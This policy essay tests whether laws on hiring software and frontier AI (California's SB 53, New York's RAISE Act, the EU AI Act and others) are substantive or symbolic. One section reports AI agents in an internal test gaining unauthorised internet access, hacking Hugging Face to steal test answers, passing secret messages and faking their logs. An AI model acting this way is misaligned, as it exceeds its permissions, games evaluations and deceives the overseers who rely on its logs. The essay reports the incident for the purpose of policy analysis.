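A weak law can be worth passing even if it reduces support for a stronger one, but a law that does nothing is rarely worth passing. Legislators therefore need to tell the two apart, preferably before they vote. With catastrophic risks, they cannot wait to see whether disasters become rarer, so they have to judge a measure by how it would work and what it would require of whom.

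### How measures become symbolic

Some measures are symbolic from the day they pass. *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception* (Newig, 2007) treats Germany's Summer Smog Act of 1995 as a typical symbolic law and the country's 1983 Ordinance on Large Combustion Plants as a typical non-symbolic one. The Summer Smog Act banned driving when ozone reached a high level, but it exempted cars with catalytic converters and many other journeys. The 1983 ordinance limited the sulphur dioxide that large power stations could emit and gave existing stations about five years to comply. Utilities fitted scrubbers, and emissions fell steeply. The ordinance followed a scare about dying forests, so alarm can also lead to substantive measures.

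Other laws start out substantive, but the organisations that have to obey them make them symbolic. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. Employers had to work out what discrimination meant and measure their own compliance, according to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the sociologist Lauren Edelman. Some responses, such as grievance procedures, spread among employers because they showed effort. Edelman's *Working law* argues that the law's ambiguity lets managers decide what it means in practice, and that judges then came to accept the procedures as evidence of fair treatment, even where hiring had hardly changed.

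*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) suggests that organisations behave like this partly because they gain legitimacy and resources by adopting the formal rules that society expects of them. Those rules may interfere with daily work, so organisations keep the two separate, which sociologists call decoupling. For example, a factory can satisfy an inspector who checks only whether it has a safety manual, even if nobody on the floor has opened it.

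### Seven tests

These accounts suggest seven questions to ask about any measure:

1. Is there a stated path from the rule to less harm?
2. Does it bind anyone?
3. Does anyone have to do what they would not have done anyway?
4. Can an outsider check?
5. Are there penalties, and staff to apply them?
6. Did anyone name in advance a result that would count as failure?
7. Can officials revise the rule as the technology changes?

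When the causal path from a measure to reduced harm is stated, critics can check each step. The path was short for the 1983 ordinance, because less sulphur leaving the chimney means less in the air that people breathe. Photo ID checks in office lobbies, Schneier's example of security theatre, have no such path, so they fail the test for a substantive measure.

The Montreal Protocol passes the test of binding someone because it required industrial countries to cut their use of CFCs. New York City's first law on algorithms set up a task force to survey the automated systems that city agencies used. The law fails the test for private companies because it did not directly apply to them, as *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) notes, although it might have influenced firms that sold software to the city.

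Even a binding rule may change nothing. The Kyoto Protocol required Russia to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, but the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut them by about a third. German utilities, by contrast, would not have bought scrubbers on their own. A rule should be compared with what people would have gone on to do without it, so one that stops a company from dropping a precaution next year is also substantive.

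Outside checks are less reliable when they depend on the party being checked. New York City's oversight of its own AI tools has this weakness because the city relies on agencies to report what they use (City & State, 2026). Hiring an auditor may not help either. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors double-check their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

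Penalties need people to impose them. For most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020, the US Federal Election Commission had too few commissioners to fine anyone. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) meets this requirement when it enforces the city's laws on sick leave and work schedules. According to citymeetings.nyc's *DCWP's role in worker protection and enforcement of workplace laws* (2025), the department secured nearly $8 million for workers in 2024.

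Few laws specify what would count as failure, but American smog rules do. A region that misses its deadline to meet the ozone standard moves into a stricter category and has to adopt tougher controls. The national antiterrorism system in Schneier's example has no such test, since its makers can claim success whatever happens.

The Montreal Protocol also does well on revision. Its members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, without negotiating a new treaty. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 fails on this criterion. It let the police read emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, on the assumption that people had abandoned messages they left on a server that long. Congress did not change the text when storage became cheap and people began keeping their old emails.

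The seven tests do not matter equally. A measure that has no plausible way of reducing harm, or that changes nobody's behaviour, is symbolic however well it does on the other tests. Outside checks, penalties and staff mostly affect whether new conduct lasts. Naming a failure and allowing revision help officials notice and fix mistakes, but a simple measure such as a stronger cockpit door can work well without either. A measure that binds nobody can still be substantive, because a statement of what people expect of each other sometimes changes behaviour. Most of these tests can be applied before a law takes effect, unlike the criteria for crime control theatre, which include that the measure has failed.

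### New York's law on hiring software

Local Law 144, which New York City enacted in late 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, regulates software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of white applicants and 35% of black applicants, the impact ratio for black applicants is:

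0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but not to improve it.

The law could therefore reduce harm, but only if other people act on the figures. Applicants could avoid employers with biased tools, and lawyers or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) could bring cases, which would give employers a reason to want fairer tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found that applicants mostly could not use the figures to choose employers. In the study, 155 trained students searched employers' websites as a job applicant would, and they often found no audit in 30 minutes. None of the audits they did find explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Applicants also had no figures on human recruiters, who might be more biased than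 the software.

The legal route has become weaker too. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the "disparate impact" part of civil rights law. It protects workers from hiring practices that create unfair barriers for one group, even if nobody meant to discriminate.

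Local Law 144 binds employers and employment agencies, but not the software companies that build most of the tools. It also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

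### What the missing audits mean

In late 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, mostly firms that hired graduates of Cornell University. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

A posting rate of 5% does not necessarily mean mass evasion, because Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for a missing document, and some of them are innocent.

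| Why the students found nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
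| It sends its notices by email or post | No, as far as the notices are concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Perhaps, since the summary must be conspicuous |

The 18 audits would mean that 90% of covered employers had complied if the law covered only 20 of the 391, but 9% if it covered 200. Nobody outside the companies knows which is closer, because a missing audit could mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law never required an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of hiring in Barcelona, mistakenly describes all 391 as covered employers.

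Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right, but an employer with a badly biased tool would have a strong reason to give the same answer.

The law did lead several employers to commission audits, and one told the researchers it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their software does and ask whether they need it. But an employer that gives up a tool may go back to recruiters who discriminate more than the tool did.

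The published audits probably give too favourable a picture. Only nine of the 386 ratios in them were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The city also largely lets auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). As in Gujarat before the experiment, the company that needs a good result hires the auditor.

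### Enforcement since 2023

The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. An employer that sees a 5% chance of paying the maximum has an expected loss of about $27,000. It may accept that loss to keep a damaging audit from lawyers who could use it in a discrimination case.

The chance of paying a penalty has been low. The city made the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection responsible for enforcement. Its commissioner told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). It had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

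In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same group. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller to the hotline was told to complain to the employer they were calling about. The Comptroller concluded that the agency could look for violations itself but rarely did, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought it could act only on complaints.

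DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because it would not see such evidence under null compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better complaint handling and more use of the city's technology experts. But it would not research why complaints were so rare or set up a process to look for violations that no one had complained about.

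The agency has since become much stronger. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money, more staff and a research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. If he applies that strategy to Local Law 144, the law could start to pass the test of penalties and staff without any change to its text.

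The law would still have no agreed measure of failure, because the city set no target for how many employers should publish audits or how much discrimination should fall. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, but officials who choose the standard after seeing the results can call almost anything a success.

DCWP (2023) published two drafts of its rules and held a hearing on each, so it has a procedure for revising them. But revision can also weaken a law. In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society objected that a draft defined the covered tools more narrowly than the law did. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that produces a simple score or ranking of applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and would have employers send their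 audits to one public collection. Colorado faces the same problem of defining which tools are covered. Its attorney general is seeking views on when a tool "materially influences" a decision, before new rules take effect in January 2027 (Ogletree Deakins, 2026).

Local Law 144 is better described as weak than symbolic, since it changed what some employers did. Its worst fault is that employers decide whether it covers them. This makes the audits hard to check and the fines hard to impose, so more staff alone will not fix the problem.

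### When the tests mislead

A rule that fails most of these tests can still create an office that matters later. When the EEOC opened in 1965, it could investigate complaints and encourage settlements but could not take an employer to court, and critics called it a toothless tiger. But it also wrote guidelines on hiring tests, and the Supreme Court relied on them in 1971 when it ruled that an employer could break the law by using a test that excluded black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants and had nothing to do with the job. In 1972, Congress gave the commission the power to sue. The impact ratios in New York's audits descend from the commission's early work on hiring tests.

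Supporters of any empty law can promise that it will lead to something more, so they should have to say what any office it creates would do and which later law would need that office. The case for this promise is much weaker for a task force that publishes one report and disbands than for a permanent staff who learn how an industry works.

A costly rule can also do well on most of the tests and still miss the danger. *Applied and Filtered* examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired. The ratio of women's chance of being hired to men's was about 0.93, above the 0.8 threshold. But at the shortlisting stage the ratio was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries. An audit of the overall result would have missed both gaps. They do not prove discrimination, because men and women may have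 wanted different jobs, but an auditor should look into them.

An audit can also miss discrimination that it isn't required to test for. In the first American settlement over discrimination by hiring software, in 2023, a tutoring company agreed to pay $365,000 after its system rejected older applicants. Local Law 144 requires audits for sex and race but not age, so even a careful and expensive audit could have found no problem with that system.

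The best protection against this mistake is to take a known case of the harm and ask at which point the rule would have stopped it. An explanation from the rule's drafters of how it would reduce harm isn't enough.

### Intention and effect

It is usually hard to establish whether a measure's sponsors wanted credit more than results, so their apparent motives are a poor test of whether it is symbolic. Local Law 144 looks like a parting gesture because it passed in the last month of Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration, with no new money for enforcement. But its sponsor had introduced it nearly two years earlier, in early 2020, which suggests some commitment. The dozens of council members who voted on it probably had different reasons.

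Effect is a better basis for judgment than intent because it matters more to the people in danger. A biased tool rejects the same applicants whether the council was cynical or sincere. There may also be no deceiver. Newig argues that symbolic laws can reflect citizens' readiness to let themselves be deceived. If drivers want clean air but also want to keep driving, a smog law full of exemptions lets them believe the air will improve while they keep driving.

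Whether a measure is substantive depends on the effect people could reasonably have expected from it, given what they knew at the time. A rule that halves the chance of a catastrophe is substantive even if the catastrophe happens the next year.

Motives still help predict what officials will do when a law turns out to have a gap. A council will probably close the gap if it wanted results and leave it if it wanted credit. The 17 possible violations that the Comptroller identified in New York are a chance to test this prediction. DCWP would not commit to investigating them fully, though it said it might look at some.

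## How AI risk measures from 2023 to 2026 fare on these tests

The first government measures on frontier AI were mostly executive orders and promises. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. The promise was not legally binding, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks around the deadline. American states then began to require such frameworks by law.

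### California's law and the bill it replaced

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its heaviest requirements on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

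SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring leading developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2026 and to keep the ability to shut their models down. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the later focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, including its provisions on developers' liability.

Legislators then weakened SB 53 before passing it, after lobbying by the technology industry, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The late amendments cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, made risk assessments of internally used models confidential, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a list from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower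 protections, which matters because AI companies often hire outsiders to test their models. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) considers the protections largely illusory.

Defenders of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that regulating early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Casper and colleagues made the same argument for process rules, and the law's first year is a fair test of it.

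### The hack that California did not count

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test had gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a technology company, to try to steal the test's answers. The agents left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In August a state official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

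SB 53's definitions explain why. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and the hack injured nobody. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls is reportable only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. A cybersecurity test is not obviously designed to make agents fake their logs, so a stricter office might have demanded a report.

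SB 1047 would have covered incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and he is probably right. Near misses are the best evidence available about a danger that has never fully materialised, so a law meant to produce evidence should require them to be reported, just as American airlines have to report a fire in flight even if nobody is hurt.

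It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, but an annual audit could easily have missed it. A legal right to audit might have helped more afterwards. OpenAI chose to admit investigators from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but limited them to 18 days of activity. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded. As a result, outsiders learned a lot about what the agents did but little about what OpenAI's managers knew.

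The hack has at least prompted California to reconsider SB 53. On 18 September Newsom told state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory outside verification, shutdown switches and wider incident reporting (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, now want SB 53 strengthened. The attorney general is investigating the hack.

### Whether developers follow their own frameworks

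SB 53 lets each company choose its own safety rules and then requires it to follow them. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework the law requires, promising to rate each new model from one to three on four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such ratings for three releases between June and September, including GPT-6 Astra. It alleges at least three violations, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

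OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. But the older policy does not assess loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had just illustrated.

If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke its promise despite SB 53. But without the specific promise that the law made OpenAI publish, the watchdog would have had nothing to compare the releases with. This is a gain on the test of outside checking, though it will have little effect if the state does not act. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or $3 million for three. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and OpenAI's revenue is much higher.

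The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a commitment to "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to four ratings. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that all three leading developers have abandoned or sidestepped some of their own safety promises in the past two years. It adds that no law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify any important change to its framework, which may embarrass a company that weakens its framework but does not prevent it from doing so.

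The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the regular summaries, which are due even when nothing has changed, could become a formality unless officials analyse and share them. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters (2025) that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A developer that reports no incidents may have had none to report or may have withheld one, and New York City's missing bias audits are ambiguous in a similar way.

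SB 53 therefore looks like a weak measure, since it has changed what companies publish but has not clearly changed how they build or test models. *Trust but Verify* is more hopeful, but it also says that California must get enough information about serious incidents and strengthen outside assessment. Its contributors are well informed, but some have a stake in the subject. One has since joined the state office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

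### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was weakened on its way into law. The version that Salib defended required developers to take appropriate precautions against disasters. According to CalMatters, Governor Hochul credited California's SB 53 as the act's basis when she signed it in December 2025, and legislators were expected to rewrite much of it to match. Like SB 53, the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a handful of companies according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. It differs mainly in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and in creating an office to oversee them. It takes effect in January 2027.

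The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomes the match because it avoids a patchwork of conflicting state rules. Companies that already comply in California will have little to change, so the law will cost them little but also add little safety. The two states' laws also share important limits. For example, developers are learning to build capable models with less computing power, so a threshold of 10²⁶ operations may eventually exclude models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover. New York's new office could still prove valuable, as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission did after a weak start, if it hires people who understand the companies.

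Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, addresses the most obvious gap by requiring an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices. No other American jurisdiction requires this. Dunne (2026) writes that the three state laws appear to be coordinated, with California covering transparency, New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding audits.

An Illinois auditor could notice missing risk ratings without waiting for a watchdog group. But an audit against a company's own framework can show only whether the company kept its promises, and those promises may have been weak. The reliability of the audits also depends on who chooses and pays the auditors, as it did in Gujarat. Unless a state fund or something similar pays them, Illinois may get favourable reports about companies whose precautions have not improved.

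### A voluntary order with export controls behind it

The main federal measure looked weaker than any of these state laws but had far more effect. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that told national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies were then to design a framework for developers to volunteer unreleased models for review, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The government would get access up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

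Ten days later, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, calls this a "chaotic" ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The models became available again on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

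The order itself still compelled nobody. The government had used a separate power to coerce one company, which gave others good reason to volunteer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result involuntary preapproval. The more left-wing Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Edelman expected laws to require less than their wording suggests, but this order came to require more. Testing whether a measure binds therefore requires looking at what else its sponsors can do to those who refuse.

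The measure could plausibly reduce harm. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, delaying its release gives defenders time to fix some of them before attackers get the model. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order created the basic structure of a workable system and should have made it compulsory. Even Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

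Outsiders cannot tell whether the government is using this power well. It reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner could not establish which models it covers, who may read it, or whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. Publishing the cyberattack test might help attackers, which is a good reason to keep it secret, but companies still have a right to know when they need approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the Anthropic withdrawal had more to do with a long feud between the company and the administration than with the model's dangers. Published criteria would make that much easier to check.

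Two other critics treat the episode as part of a pattern. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes it as another case of the executive governing by broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Axios describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. The chief advantage of such a policy over a statute is that officials can respond quickly to a surprising model. But a developer that does not know the rules cannot design a model to meet them, and may instead put its effort into staying on good terms with officials.

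The White House also reached an accord with AI executives in September 2026. An accord cannot create legal duties by itself, but after June, companies would have been unwise to assume they could safely ignore it.

The federal measures were clearly substantive in one respect, because they changed when two leading developers released their models and to whom. They may also have been excessive, but judging that would require knowing what the models could do and what the government learned during the 19 days when Anthropic's models were unavailable.

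### Europe's rules and the Paris Call

The European Union has the most complete binding rules. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

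A European fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. If compliance cost the company $10 million, even a 2% chance of the full European fine would make complying worthwhile. In California, paying the maximum $1 million fine for a single violation would be cheaper than complying, apart from the damage to the company's reputation.

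High fines do not help if the duty to report incidents is unclear. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption to critical infrastructure, so a near miss may not qualify. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software components. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute wants officials to interpret the duty according to its purpose and to give companies more reason to report voluntarily.

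The European and Californian laws thus have a similar fault, an unclear definition of an incident, despite their very different penalties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international approaches, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope may seem small but have often seriously obstructed legislation. In these two laws, definitions and scope also determined what officials heard about. A clearer definition would probably improve either law more than a higher fine would.

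The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security does much worse on the tests. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

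A company could sign the Call and change nothing, since it can decide for itself when testing is appropriate. The promise of shared alerts is more useful. If one developer's agents escape by exploiting a flaw, other developers may be using the same software, and a quick warning would help them even if no law required it. A voluntary agreement might also lead each company to expect the others to test, which is how Cooter thinks a statement can change conduct. However, this is harder because Google and Meta did not sign, so signatories that test carefully would still face large competitors that had not made the same promise.

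The Seoul promise of 2024 was as voluntary as the Paris Call, but it specified a document that each company had to publish and a deadline, so anyone could see which companies had failed to publish on time. The Paris Call is symbolic so far, and its members could improve it considerably by adding the same two requirements.

### Pauses by companies

Companies can act faster than governments, and some did in late 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The stated aims were better security and alignment, the work of making a model reliably do what its developers intend. Smaller research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will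 wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of its length. The estimate depends on a model of AI progress and could easily be wrong by several days, but a small number is plausible because other developers continue to train their models and Anthropic can use the time for experiments that make its later training more efficient.

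The delay does almost nothing to slow AI down, since it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but that was not its main stated purpose. If the extra time makes the next model much harder to steal, those two or three days are a poor measure of the delay's value. Anthropic gets 14 to 21 days of preparation for each day that dangerous capabilities are postponed.

That ratio overstates the delay's value, because Anthropic's safety staff would have been working during those six weeks anyway. The delay helps only with precautions that need to be in place before training starts. These include stronger security, because a thief can copy a partly trained model, and alignment research that changes the training itself. But better misuse filters could be built while the model was training.

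People outside Anthropic can't easily check any of this. The training delay could pass more of the tests if Anthropic stated what has to improve before training begins, then asked an independent team to try to steal a dummy model before and after the work. If the team succeeded just as easily the second time, the delay would have failed at one of its aims. The pause on releases is easier to check because customers can see whether a new model has appeared. It also costs Anthropic revenue.

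OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs with no live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The pause was much shorter than Anthropic's delay, but it is easier to see how it would reduce harm. It also led to specific changes that an auditor could test. Stopping output within 35 seconds would help somewhat against agents that needed hours to organise an attack, if someone noticed them and gave the order.

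No company can pause for long if it expects competitors to overtake it. According to Nolan and Forlini, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for the government to help coordinate an international slowdown with China. A company that believed in slowing down and feared its competitors would ask for this, though critics may see it as an excuse for carrying on until someone else acts.

### The measures compared

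The table gives a provisional judgement on each measure.

| Measure | New conduct required | Who can check | Judgement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers publish safety rules and follow them | State officials, and the public in part | Weak |
| New York's RAISE Act | Little beyond SB 53, but faster incident reports | A new state office | Probably weak, but not yet in force |
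| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers undergo independent audits | Outside auditors | Could be substantive if the auditors are independent |
| Federal order and export controls | In practice, developers submit to federal review | Only the government | Substantive and possibly excessive |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers test models and reduce serious risks | The AI Office | Substantive if the Commission enforces them |
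| Paris Call | Nothing definite | Nobody with any authority | Symbolic |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic starts one training run later | Nobody outside the company | Negligible as a slowdown, unknown for security |

The measures that bind developers most tightly are harder to check than some weaker ones. Federal officials have changed release plans within days while explaining little. California has published its rules in full but has not yet made a company change a model.

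Few of these measures look like gestures demanded by a frightened public. SB 53 became law months before the Hugging Face hack, and lobbying explains its weakness better than panic does. The Paris Call comes closest, since it followed a summer of alarming incidents and lets leaders show concern while giving up almost nothing.

### What the experts expected

A panel of specialists would have predicted only part of this. In January and February 2025, the research institute RAND asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy how desirable and feasible 11 types of measure were as ways to reduce the chance of a catastrophe (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses.

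The experts were not optimistic about most of the measures, and over the three rounds they became more sceptical that the measures were feasible. They thought the most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They considered compulsory audits, compulsory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

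Some of the panel's doubts about feasibility look too strong in hindsight. Illinois required audits about 17 months after the panel finished, and in June 2026 the federal government restricted one company's models. But Congress has not passed a comprehensive law, so the panel's main federal prediction has held up so far. Experts in a Delphi study also cannot easily anticipate a shock like the summer's incidents, which changed what politicians would support.

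It is harder to say whether the experts were right about what works. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack when no state law required it to, which supports the experts' interest in encouraging disclosure. The record of voluntary standards is less encouraging, given how often companies have revised their own. The published ratings also combine effectiveness with political feasibility, which legislators should consider separately. A compulsory audit could be very effective and still rate badly because the experts expected Congress to reject it. Only 24 people took part, so inviting a few different people might have changed the ranking.

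Romanosky and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from being sued for looking for dangerous flaws. The events of 2026 support this recommendation, because outsiders found much of what the public knows about developers' failures. Safe harbours would also cost little and could be combined with any of the state laws.

### Bills in progress

Stronger proposals have followed the weak laws fairly quickly. On 7 December 2026 California lawmakers introduced a package that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, set safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). CBS News's *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that the attorney general and a state senator are backing a bill to slow the technology's advance. SB 53 was a little over 14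 months old by then, so it had not ended demand for a stronger law. It may still have reduced that demand until the hack revived it, but nobody can observe what legislators would have proposed if neither SB 53 nor the hack had happened.

A draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, includes transparency rules, incident reports and independent verification, but would also restrict state rules for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. Little would be lost if the federal duties were at least as strong as the states'. But if Congress weakened them as California weakened SB 53, the restriction could block better state rules, as the first federal cigarette label law did.

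All three state laws already let developers meet some duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. A bar on state rules is therefore not needed just to spare companies duplicate paperwork. But officials could not apply the exemption to the current federal framework, because it is secret and they would need to read it first.

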